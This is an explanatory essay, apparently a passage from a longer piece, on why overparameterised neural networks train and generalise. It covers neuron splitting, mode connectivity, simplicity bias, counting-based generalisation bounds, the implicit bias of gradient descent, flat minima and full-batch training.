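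In these experiments, 94% of runs with 20 neurons failed to reach a perfect solution, although many existed. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that a network of exactly the right size has one isolated perfect solution for each ordering of its neurons, so a network with 20 neurons has 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) of them.

Adding extra neurons completely changed the outcome at these sizes. But with one extra neuron, training gets stuck more often as the target gets larger, so larger targets may need more than two extra neurons. Safran and Shamir leave that question open. For finite training sets, they cite several proofs that a network has no bad local minima once it is large enough compared with the data.

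### How spare neurons join solutions together

Reordering neurons and rescaling weights turn one solution into others without changing the network's size. A wider network can also produce new solutions by splitting a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 10. We can replace it with two neurons that have the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights of 6 and 4, 9 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 10. Every pair gives the same function, so the single solution becomes a line of solutions in the wider network's weight space.

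ReLU networks also allow the opposite split, which divides the incoming weights between two neurons and gives both the full outgoing weight. A spare neuron can also have any incoming weights if its outgoing weight is zero.

This freedom connects solutions that were separate. Call two neurons P and Q, and suppose that a third, S, is spare and has an outgoing weight of zero. We can swap P and Q without ever raising the loss:

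1. Change the incoming weights of S until they match those of P, then move P's outgoing weight gradually over to S.
2. P is now spare. Change its incoming weights to match those of Q, and move Q's outgoing weight over to P.
3. Q is now spare. Change its incoming weights to match those of S, and move S's outgoing weight over to Q.

P and Q have traded places, and S is spare again. This is like swapping the contents of two glasses using an empty third one. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one extra neuron in each layer is enough to join all the reordered copies of a solution into a single connected set.

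Widening a network also multiplies saddles, because splitting the neurons of a smaller network at a zero-gradient point gives zero-gradient points in the larger one. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* counts the flat pieces that make up the set of saddles and the set of solutions. The saddle pieces far outnumber the solution pieces when the network has only slight excess width, and the reverse is true when the excess is large. A network just wide enough to have connected solutions may therefore still be hard to train.

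### Better-conditioned solutions

A connected set of solutions can still be slow to reach if the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature near a solution is 16 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is 0.125 here. At that limit, each step removes only an eighth of the remaining distance in the low-curvature direction. The ratio of the largest to the smallest positive curvature is the condition number, and training is easier when it is close to 1.

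Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, show that splitting neurons can improve this ratio without changing the function. When one neuron becomes m equal copies, the curvature that belongs to each duplicated weight falls by a factor of m, and the curvature that belongs to each shared-out weight rises by the same factor. If the 16 belongs to a duplicated weight and the 1 to a shared-out weight, the results are:

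| Copies of the neuron | Curvatures | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 and 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 and 8 | 4 |

The product is always 16, but the sum is smallest at four copies, where the two curvatures are equal. This example is as favourable as possible, because each curvature belongs to a single weight. If the steep and shallow directions mix many weights, splitting may help little. Sareen and colleagues found that the steepest directions in three trained networks were more concentrated on particular weights than random directions would be, so splitting could help there.

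They also argue that a wider network is more likely to start near a solution. Their proof gives a lower bound on how much adding one neuron multiplies the probability that a random starting point has a loss below a small tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.0001, with the formula's other constants set to 1, adding a sixth neuron multiplies the probability by at least 1.4, and adding a tenth multiplies it by at least 4. Extra width may also favour simple functions, if functions that need few neurons gain the most from it.

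However, with the same simple constants, the formula gives a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of starting near a solution with five neurons. Even a large multiple of that would leave almost every start far from a solution. The proof covers networks with one input and one output, and solutions with fairly small weights. It also assumes that the smaller network has no flat directions at its solutions, which is true only if it has no spare neurons. The bound therefore applies to the first spare neuron, and further ones would need a separate argument.

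In most of the experiments, wider "student" networks are trained to reproduce the outputs of a small "teacher" network. In one, a student with ten neurons learned a teacher with two. Eight of the student's neurons formed two clusters, one for each teacher neuron, and the outgoing weights in each cluster added up to that teacher neuron's weight (10 for one, 8 for the other). The remaining two neurons cancelled each other out. In another small test, the measured curvature matched the theory's prediction to within 0.03%.

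Wider students, up to 16 times as wide as their teachers, had lower condition numbers and needed fewer steps. Conditioning also improved with width in image networks and in a small transformer that learned the text of *Alice in Wonderland* one character at a time. It improved without a teacher too, in networks that learned house prices or the true CIFAR10 labels. These trends fit the theory, but they don't show that splitting is the cause, because width also changes other things, including the tangent kernel.

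The theory assumes that some network of finite width represents the target exactly. Sareen and colleagues defend this with universal approximation, which doesn't guarantee an exact match. For instance, no finite ReLU network computes x² exactly on an interval, because its output consists of straight pieces. They describe their main result as one about which solutions exist, and it doesn't prove that gradient descent ends at the well-conditioned ones.

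### Paths between separately trained networks

If solutions in real networks are connected, we should be able to move from one trained network to another while keeping the loss low. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits two groups, led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov, with first constructing such paths at scale. In 2018 they connected independently trained networks with curved paths along which the loss stayed low. These networks had all trained successfully, so the paths are evidence about the solutions that gradient descent finds, but they don't show how it reaches them from a random start.

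Straight paths are a stricter test. *BUMP* (2026) uses the standard loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the average loss at its ends. The order of the neurons alone can create a barrier. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons computes |x| if their incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two networks, however, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. On the examples x = 1 and x = −1, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 along the line, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the neurons of one network back removes it.

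Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the barriers between real networks come from differences in the order of their neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, too many to test, so Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed a method that goes through the layers one at a time and finds the order that makes one network's weights as similar as possible to the other's. For a single layer, this is a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly. *BUMP* reports that they reached a barrier of zero between independently trained networks after reordering the neurons in one of them.

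Keller Jordan and colleagues later showed that averaging two aligned networks can shrink the variation in hidden units' activity, and they proposed a rescaling to correct this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) notes that reordering had worked for shallow networks and, under certain conditions, for some deep image classifiers, but often leaves barriers between transformers.

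Transformers have more ways to change their weights without changing their function. Each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers, and rotating that list leaves the function unchanged if the surrounding weights are rotated to match. The attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, can also be reordered. Theus and colleagues used these symmetries as well, and found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models. In some cases they allowed transformations that only approximately preserve the function. This lowered the barriers further, but makes the result weaker evidence that the original solutions differed only by symmetry.

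*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the method to networks that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only some of them for each input. It matches the experts between two networks, then the neurons inside each matched pair of experts. This matching gave low-loss straight paths between fine-tuned models.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that two separately trained networks can be averaged without reordering their neurons if the networks are wide enough. As the width grew, the average performed better, until it matched the originals. A low barrier between two wide networks is therefore not enough to show that they are nearly the same network with its neurons in a different order, or that Wolfram's differently built walls are more alike than they look.

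## Are simple functions easier to hit by chance?

The functions that fit the training examples take up unequal shares of weight space. Randomly chosen weights produce some functions far more often than others, and the common ones are mostly simple. This is one reason to expect gradient descent to find a solution that works on new data.

### An uneven map from weights to functions

A single unit with two inputs shows how unevenly weight settings can be divided among functions. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 weight settings. There are 16 possible functions of the two inputs, because each of the four input pairs can have either output.

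| Function | Weight settings that give it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| "Exactly one input is 1", "the inputs are equal", "the inputs are not both 1" | 0 |

A random draw gives "always 0" 44% of the time and never gives "exactly one input is 1".

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from parameters to functions in a network with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output of 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew weights at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common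 one appeared in about 1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. If the 1/(89r) pattern also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple, meaning that their outputs compressed well. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans the string and stores each new pattern in a dictionary. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so its complexity, K, is low. They used K in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

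The probability of each function stayed below a bound of the form 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's complexity and a and b depend only on the network. The bound comes from a general result about input-output maps, which doesn't prove that a map favours some outputs but implies that any it strongly favours must be simple. The researchers concluded that networks generalise because real-world targets are simple too, assuming that SGD picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume in parameter space.

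### What happens when the bias is weaker?

A network can have a simplicity bias but generalise well for some other reason. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the bias matters by varying its strength. The experiment used the same seven inputs, but with ten layers of tanh units, because the simplicity bias of a tanh network depends on the size of its random weights. The bias is strong when the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and much weaker at 8, whereas in a ReLU network it hardly changes with the size of the weights.

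At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a given function with complexity K falls roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since most strings have no pattern to compress. A particular function with K = 20 is about 2⁸⁰ times as likely as one with K = 100, but there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions at K = 100, so a random draw is about equally likely to land at either level of complexity.

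At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this isn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Even if the bias toward simplicity weakened only slightly, so that probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at K = 100 would together be 2⁸, or 256, times as likely as those at K = 20.

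Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picks one of them at random, with equal probability, does no better than guessing on the test inputs. The strongly biased network did well on simple targets. The weakly biased one did significantly worse on them, usually ending at a function more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

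In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily. The strongly biased network's error barely changed, because its bias already made it unlikely to choose the more complex functions.

Larger random weights also made fully connected networks generalise worse on the handwritten digit dataset MNIST and on CIFAR10. Corrupting up to half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the difference in generalisation between networks with strong and weak bias toward simple functions.

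Changing the size of the starting weights also changes how SGD moves, so worse generalisation alone doesn't prove that the bias is responsible. Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence by predicting, fairly accurately, how complex the functions found by SGD would be. They combined the random-draw probabilities with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, a calculation they could do only for the seven-input network. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all. They expect the features SGD learns to explain much of why the best networks beat other methods on large datasets.

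### From probability to a number of examples

A guarantee about test error can use a simplicity bias instead of the number of weights. Suppose a target function gives the right answer for every input, and a random draw of weights produces it with probability p. Guess and check draws weights until a draw fits all the training examples. It stops when it draws the target, at the latest, so it tries at most 1/p functions on average. Because the draws don't depend on the data, this amounts to listing about 1/p functions in advance and picking the first one that fits.

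A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs gets one random example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It gets n examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The list of 1/p functions should therefore contain at most e^(−εn)/p bad functions that fit everything. This number falls below 1 when

n > ln(1/p) / ε

If p = 2^(−1000) and the allowed error is 10%, then ln(1/p) is about 693 and the formula gives about 6,900 examples. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a precise version with an extra term for confidence. Being 95% sure of the result takes about 110 more examples.

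The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, a standard guarantee that treats all weight settings alike would need about 55 million examples to reach the same error.

The proof also limits how common bad solutions can be. With 10,000 examples and the same p, solutions with more than 10% error take up only about 10⁻²² of the volume of all solutions, except for extremely unlucky training sets. So Wilson's view that good solutions take up most of the volume is correct whenever p is large enough for the amount of data.

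The argument correctly gives no guarantee that networks will generalise from random labels. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign ten classes to 50,000 images, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a typical random labeling has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. That makes ln(1/p) at least 115,000, and dividing by 50,000 examples gives an error limit of 230%.

### How a large network contains copies of a small one

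For the guarantee to be useful, p must not shrink too fast as the network grows. Buzaglo and colleagues explain why it doesn't with an example about computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of 1,000 random bits, but the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. A program that ends after 10 bits leaves 990 bits free, so it appears in 2⁹⁹⁰ versions and has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. One that ends after 500 bits has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. If the strings had 2,000 bits, these probabilities would be the same. The bias towards short programs comes entirely from the ignored bits, and it would disappear if each program had only one version.

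In a neural network, the weights into unused hidden units are like the ignored bits. Suppose a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output computes the target. We can copy it into a network with 1,000 hidden units, where each weight has one of four values, including zero, and there are no offsets. Five of the hidden units take the small network's weights, and the other 995 get an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes 50 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights. The remaining 9,950 weights lead into the unused units and can take any of the four values without changing the output.

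The large network therefore contains at least 4⁹⁹⁵⁰ copies of the small one, and a random draw gives a copy with a probability of at least 4⁻¹⁰⁵⁰. For 10% error, the formula requires about 14,600 examples, compared with about 152,000 if we count all 11,000 weights. Adding one hidden unit multiplies the number of copies by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and reduces the guaranteed probability only by a factor of 4, which requires about 14 more examples. The true probability is higher because the count leaves out copies that come from reordering or splitting units.

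Extra width lowers the chance of randomly hitting a copy of a smaller network, and lowers it more in deeper networks, because each unit in the copy must put zero weight on every spare unit in the layer below. A scale factor on each unit, which many real architectures have in some form, makes this effect smaller because a single zero then switches off a whole unit.

Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small the target network would have to be for their bound to match the test error of image classifiers on ImageNet. For ResNet18, a standard network with about 30% error, the target network would have to be as small as roughly 241,000 weights, with an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18. Nobody knows whether a network that small could label every image correctly, as the target must, when the much larger ResNet18 is far from doing so. The researchers note that training might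 fail to find such a network even if it exists.

### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

This counting argument fails when weights can be any real number, because a random draw has zero probability of hitting an exact value. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing approximate copies in ReLU networks. Each weight of the small network can vary within a narrow interval. The spare units have strongly negative offsets and receive only tiny weights from the units that carry the copy, so their ReLUs output zero. The weights leading out of the spare units can then take any values in the allowed range, since they multiply zeros. These near-copies form a set with positive volume.

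Suppose the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n examples. A random solution's error, meaning the probability that a prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, is then of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has roughly W²D weights, or 10 million, about 33 times that number.

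The omitted factors are large at this size. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the full formula gives about 7 million divided by n, times a constant that Madhow and Wang don't specify. Guarantees based on the number of weights have similar extra factors, so the ratio of 33 still roughly indicates how much the small network helps. But 300,000 examples would not be enough to guarantee a low error.

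Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. Their proof adds a narrow spike to the small network at each corrupted example, so that it fits the wrong labels and stays correct almost everywhere else. With m corrupted labels, the error bound is of order W(wD + m)d/n. In the example above, wD is 100, so 100 corrupted labels double the bound. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound can't fall below roughly W times that share. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this is far above 100%. Real networks do much better, as the experiment with partly randomised labels showed.

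### Simple for which architecture?

All of these results assume that the target is simple for the network, which depends on the architecture. In the two-input example, "exactly one input is 1" is easy to describe in words, but the network can't compute it with any setting of its weights.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and computed their outputs across a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of these outputs by how quickly they varied, what order of polynomial was needed to describe them, and how well they compressed. Nearly all the random ReLU networks had simple outputs, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activity to a standard range) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) also lowered complexity. Tanh and sine units raised it when the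 networks were deep or had large weights, and so did gates, which multiply one signal by another. Extra width made no difference. Random transformers also produced simple sequences.

The researchers then built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions over quickly varying ones. Its weights set the strengths of waves of different frequencies, and with random weights it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. This is a problem for Wolfram's view that almost any rich system will work. A system can be rich enough to fit the data and easy to train, but still fail on new data because it lacks a useful bias.

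A bias towards simple functions can also be too strong. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an automated search to design new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights, and an outer loop adjusted the activation function to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that many networks already use, and brought little improvement.

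The new activation functions helped much more when a network had to predict a digit's value as a number than when it had to choose one of ten classes. They also closed the gap between plain networks and decision trees on tables of mixed data, where a small change in an input such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly. Where performance improved, the networks had learned more complex functions. ReLU's bias seems to suit image classification particularly well, perhaps because researchers spent years choosing architectures that worked on images.

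### Does volume explain anything?

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that large volume is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the network and training set, so we can't identify good solutions without knowing the target. Simplicity bias, by contrast, is a property of the network and its random weights.

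The size of the good region can't be the starting point for an explanation. If the target were a random function, the same network would have the same bias, and nearly all of its solutions would be bad. An explanation based on simplicity can also be circular, if "simple" just means "likely under random weights". Mingard and colleagues avoid this by measuring complexity with a compression method that doesn't involve the network. Buzaglo and colleagues avoid it by counting the weight settings that produce the same function, which gives a reason why targets that need few units occupy a large volume of weight space. Either way, the claim that real-world targets are simple still needs separate evidence.

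It would also be infeasible to find a trained network of practical size by drawing weights at random. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. It was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The base-2 logarithm of 10^360,000,000 is also a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model's behaviour. It comes to about 39 bits for each of the 31 million weights, so the estimate gives no sign that the trained model has a short description. However, the method often gives only a lower bound on the probability, so the true description could be much shorter.

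The guarantees are for guess and check, but people train networks with gradient descent instead. The guarantees apply to gradient descent only if it picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a method that often ends at bad solutions must favour a region that takes up a tiny share of the volume. Gradient descent could do that, because it follows the slope from its starting weights and doesn't sample the solutions evenly.

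## Which solutions does gradient descent prefer?

Gradient descent often ends at a particular kind of solution, even though all solutions have the same loss. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because the loss doesn't specify it. It adds to the architecture's own bias towards simple functions. In the simplest models, researchers can calculate exactly where training will end.

### The smallest weights that fit

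In the model y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², each weight multiplies one of the input's features, (1, x, x²). The gradient of the squared error on an example is a multiple of that example's features, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training example's features to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of the training examples' features throughout training.

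For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the features are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Every linear combination of these vectors has equal second and third entries, so w₁ equals w₂ throughout training. Fitting the points requires w₀ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, so training ends at w₁ = w₂ = ½. The resulting curve predicts 3 at x = 2, while the straight line through the points predicts 2.

It is also the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Any other solution differs from it by a change that leaves both training predictions the same. Such a change is at right angles to both examples' features, and therefore to the solution, so by Pythagoras's theorem adding it always increases the norm. The squared norm is ½ for this solution, 1 for the straight line and 4,705 for 49x² − 48x. Gradient descent avoids that last curve without any penalty on large weights.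 This result depends on the starting weights, however. Vardi notes that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution closest to where it starts. If it starts at 49x² − 48x, it stays there.

The result also depends on how we write the model. Suppose the last term is cvx², where c is a fixed number and v is the weight, so the model can still compute the same functions. With c = 3, gradient descent from zero ends at 0.1x + 0.9x² and predicts 3.8 at x = 2. With c = ⅓, it ends at 0.9x + 0.1x² and predicts 2.2. Gradient descent doesn't reach the straight line in either case, though most people would probably call that the simplest fit.

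In models with more than one layer, the size of the starting weights also affects which solution training finds. Vardi describes a network in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, u² − v², and all the u's and v's start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever α is. Suppose this network must fit w₁x + w₂x² to the single point (2, 4). If α is very large, training ends at the smallest-norm solution, 0.4x + 0.8x². If α is close to zero, it ends very close to x², which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

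The difference arises because each u grows in proportion to its own size. At x = 2, the feature x² is twice as large as x, so its u grows exponentially at twice the rate. With α = 0.001, w₁ is still only about 0.001 when w₂ is close to 1 and the error is gone. Starting from small values therefore favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are near zero.

For many nonlinear networks, there is no such formula. Vardi reports a proof that, even for a single ReLU unit with squared loss, no useful function of the weights has its minimum exactly where gradient descent from zero ends. The smallest norm is still a rough guide, since gradient descent finds a solution with at most twice that norm.

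### The widest margin

Once a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy separates two classes, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

Each example's loss shrinks roughly as e^(−s), where s is the model's score for the correct class. An example with a score of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a score of 20, so the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate training. The boundary shifts until its distance to the nearest examples, called the margin, is as large as possible. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear models on separable data, and standard theory shows that a wide margin leads to good generalisation.

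Gradient descent approaches the widest margin very slowly. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/log(T) after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. But most examples have a large enough margin much earlier.

A weaker result covers homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks have this property if they have no residual connections and no offsets after the first hidden layer. Once a homogeneous network's loss is low enough, the direction of its weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin relative to the size of the weights. This point may not be even a local optimum. Vardi adds that it is not well understood which solutions gradient descent prefers in networks with residual connections, which include transformers.

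### Strong patterns first

Matrix factorisation is a common test case because it resembles a two-layer network without activation functions. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information by writing it as a product of two tables and training both. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?). Any number in the gap fits the data. If the missing number is 4, the second row is twice the first, so the table has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

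Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from a small start finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns). Later work refuted this. According to Vardi, the evidence instead suggests that training from a vanishingly small start behaves like a greedy procedure that raises the rank one step at a time until the table fits the data. In this example the greedy procedure gives 4, while minimizing the nuclear norm would give 1.

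Two separate copies of the abx model show why the rank grows in steps. Suppose one copy has to reach ab = 4 and the other ab = 1, at x = 1, and all four weights start at 0.01. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to the target, so training fits the copy with the larger target while the other is still close to its saddle point. The first product is halfway to its target at about time 1.3, when the second is only 0.0014. The second gets halfway at about time 4.6.

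Real networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues in which networks trained with SGD first made nearly the same predictions as the best linear model and only later used more complex features. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn simple or slowly varying patterns before they memorise noise.

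For very wide networks, the tangent kernel explains this order. The kernel splits the error into patterns, each of which shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Slowly varying patterns usually have larger eigenvalues. At time 0.5, a pattern with λ = 10 has less than 1% of its initial error left, while a pattern with λ = 0.1 still has 95%.

When the kernel stays fixed, this order doesn't change the final solution, so it affects generalisation only if training stops early. In matrix factorisation, the order does change the final solution, because once a rank-1 table fits all the known entries, no error remains to make a second pattern grow.

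### How step size rules out sharp solutions

The results so far mostly apply to very small steps. Larger steps add another preference, because gradient descent with step size η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. For the model abx with loss ½(ab − 2)², the curvature at a solution is a² + b² perpendicular to the curve of solutions and zero along it.

| Solution (a, b) | Curvature | Largest stable step |
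|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0.4 |
| (4, ½) | 16.25 | 0.12 |
| (100, 0.02) | about 10,000 | 0.0002 |

Suppose training starts at (4, 0.51), very close to a solution. With a step size of 0.1, training settles near (4, 0.5). With a step size of 0.2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 18. Then the weights land in a flatter region, and after about 15 steps they are close to (1.25, 1.60), where the curvature is about 4.1.

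In real networks the curvature usually rises during training. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2021 in which gradient descent with a fixed step size η reached a curvature of about 2/η and stayed there. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. If the steps were large, the curvature could drop at first, as in the example above, before rising back to the limit. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that the curvature at a single point may not be enough to judge how well the network generalises, because the weights keep moving in this regime.

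A preference for flat solutions doesn't have to affect predictions, because all the solutions in the table compute f(x) = 2x. For the parabola, the curvature of the loss depends only on the training inputs, so x and 49x² − 48x are equally flat but make very different predictions. In some networks, though, flatness does restrict the function. Vardi cites a proof that, for ReLU networks with one input, large steps favour functions that bend less overall.

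### Do flat solutions generalise better?

The idea that flat solutions generalise better goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about the same. They argued that storing the weights of a flat solution takes fewer digits, so the solution has a shorter description and should overfit less.

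*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea with experiments on batch size. Training with batches of the usual 32 to 512 or so examples led to flat solutions, while much larger batches led to sharp ones that did worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise in gradients estimated from small batches.

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks makes flatness hard to define, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling can make a solution far sharper without changing its function, as moving from (1, 2) to (100, 0.02) does in the table. Measuring the size of the low-loss region doesn't help, because for ReLU networks that region is infinitely large around every solution without an all-zero layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*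 (2021) adds that correcting for the scale of whole layers isn't enough, since single neurons can also be rescaled.

This objection refutes the claim that curvature alone determines generalisation. Among the solutions that training reaches, flatter ones may still generalise better, since SGD may never reach the rescaled copies. A link between flatness and generalisation has been proved only in a few cases, such as two-layer ReLU networks, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that these proofs are still sensitive to rescaling. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems.

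Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks trained on different amounts of data. In the most extreme comparison, one network trained on 60 images of handwritten digits reached 67.5% test accuracy, while another trained on 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, so both are solutions for the small dataset. Fan and colleagues then measured how far they could move each network's weights in 500 random directions before the loss on those 60 images passed a threshold. The network trained on 60 images was at a flatter minimum, although it generalised much worse.

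However, most sharp solutions are probably bad. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, they got solutions that were both sharp and inaccurate. When the dataset was held fixed, smaller batches led to flatter solutions and better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. Flatness therefore seems useful for comparing training methods on the same data, but it doesn't explain why more data helps.

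Studies of grokking, where test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training data, disagree about whether generalisation comes with flatter solutions. Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) and found that the low-loss region around the weights shrank as test accuracy rose. But *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a grokking study in which "relative flatness", a measure that tries to correct for rescaling, consistently predicted generalisation. In that study, pushing networks away from flat solutions also delayed generalisation considerably. The results may disagree because the two studies used different measures of flatness.

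### Is batch noise necessary?

If the noise from small batches caused good generalisation, computing the gradient on the whole dataset should remove the benefit. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
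| Full dataset, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full dataset, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The result in the second row is poor partly because full-batch descent took so few steps. Both runs went through the data 300 times, but SGD took 390 steps per pass and full-batch descent took one. Training full-batch descent for longer, and limiting the size of the gradient to stabilise training, closed most of the gap.

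The penalty in the last row gives full-batch descent a bias that SGD already has. SGD with steps of small but finite size η approximately follows the continuous descent path of a modified loss, the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the squared gradient norm averaged over batches. SGD therefore favours weights where every batch has a small gradient. Geiping and colleagues added a term of this form to the loss for full-batch descent. Adding it to SGD made almost no difference, which suggests that SGD already had most of the benefit.

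These runs still altered the training images at random. To remove this noise too, the researchers prepared ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and trained on all of them at every step. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images, so random noise is unnecessary for good generalisation on this task. But the researchers had to explicitly add back much of SGD's bias, so the experiment doesn't show that implicit bias is unimportant.

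### Adam, Muon and the choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large ones. Muon does something similar for whole weight matrices by making the singular values of each update roughly equal. Developers have recently adopted it for large models such as DeepSeek-V4.

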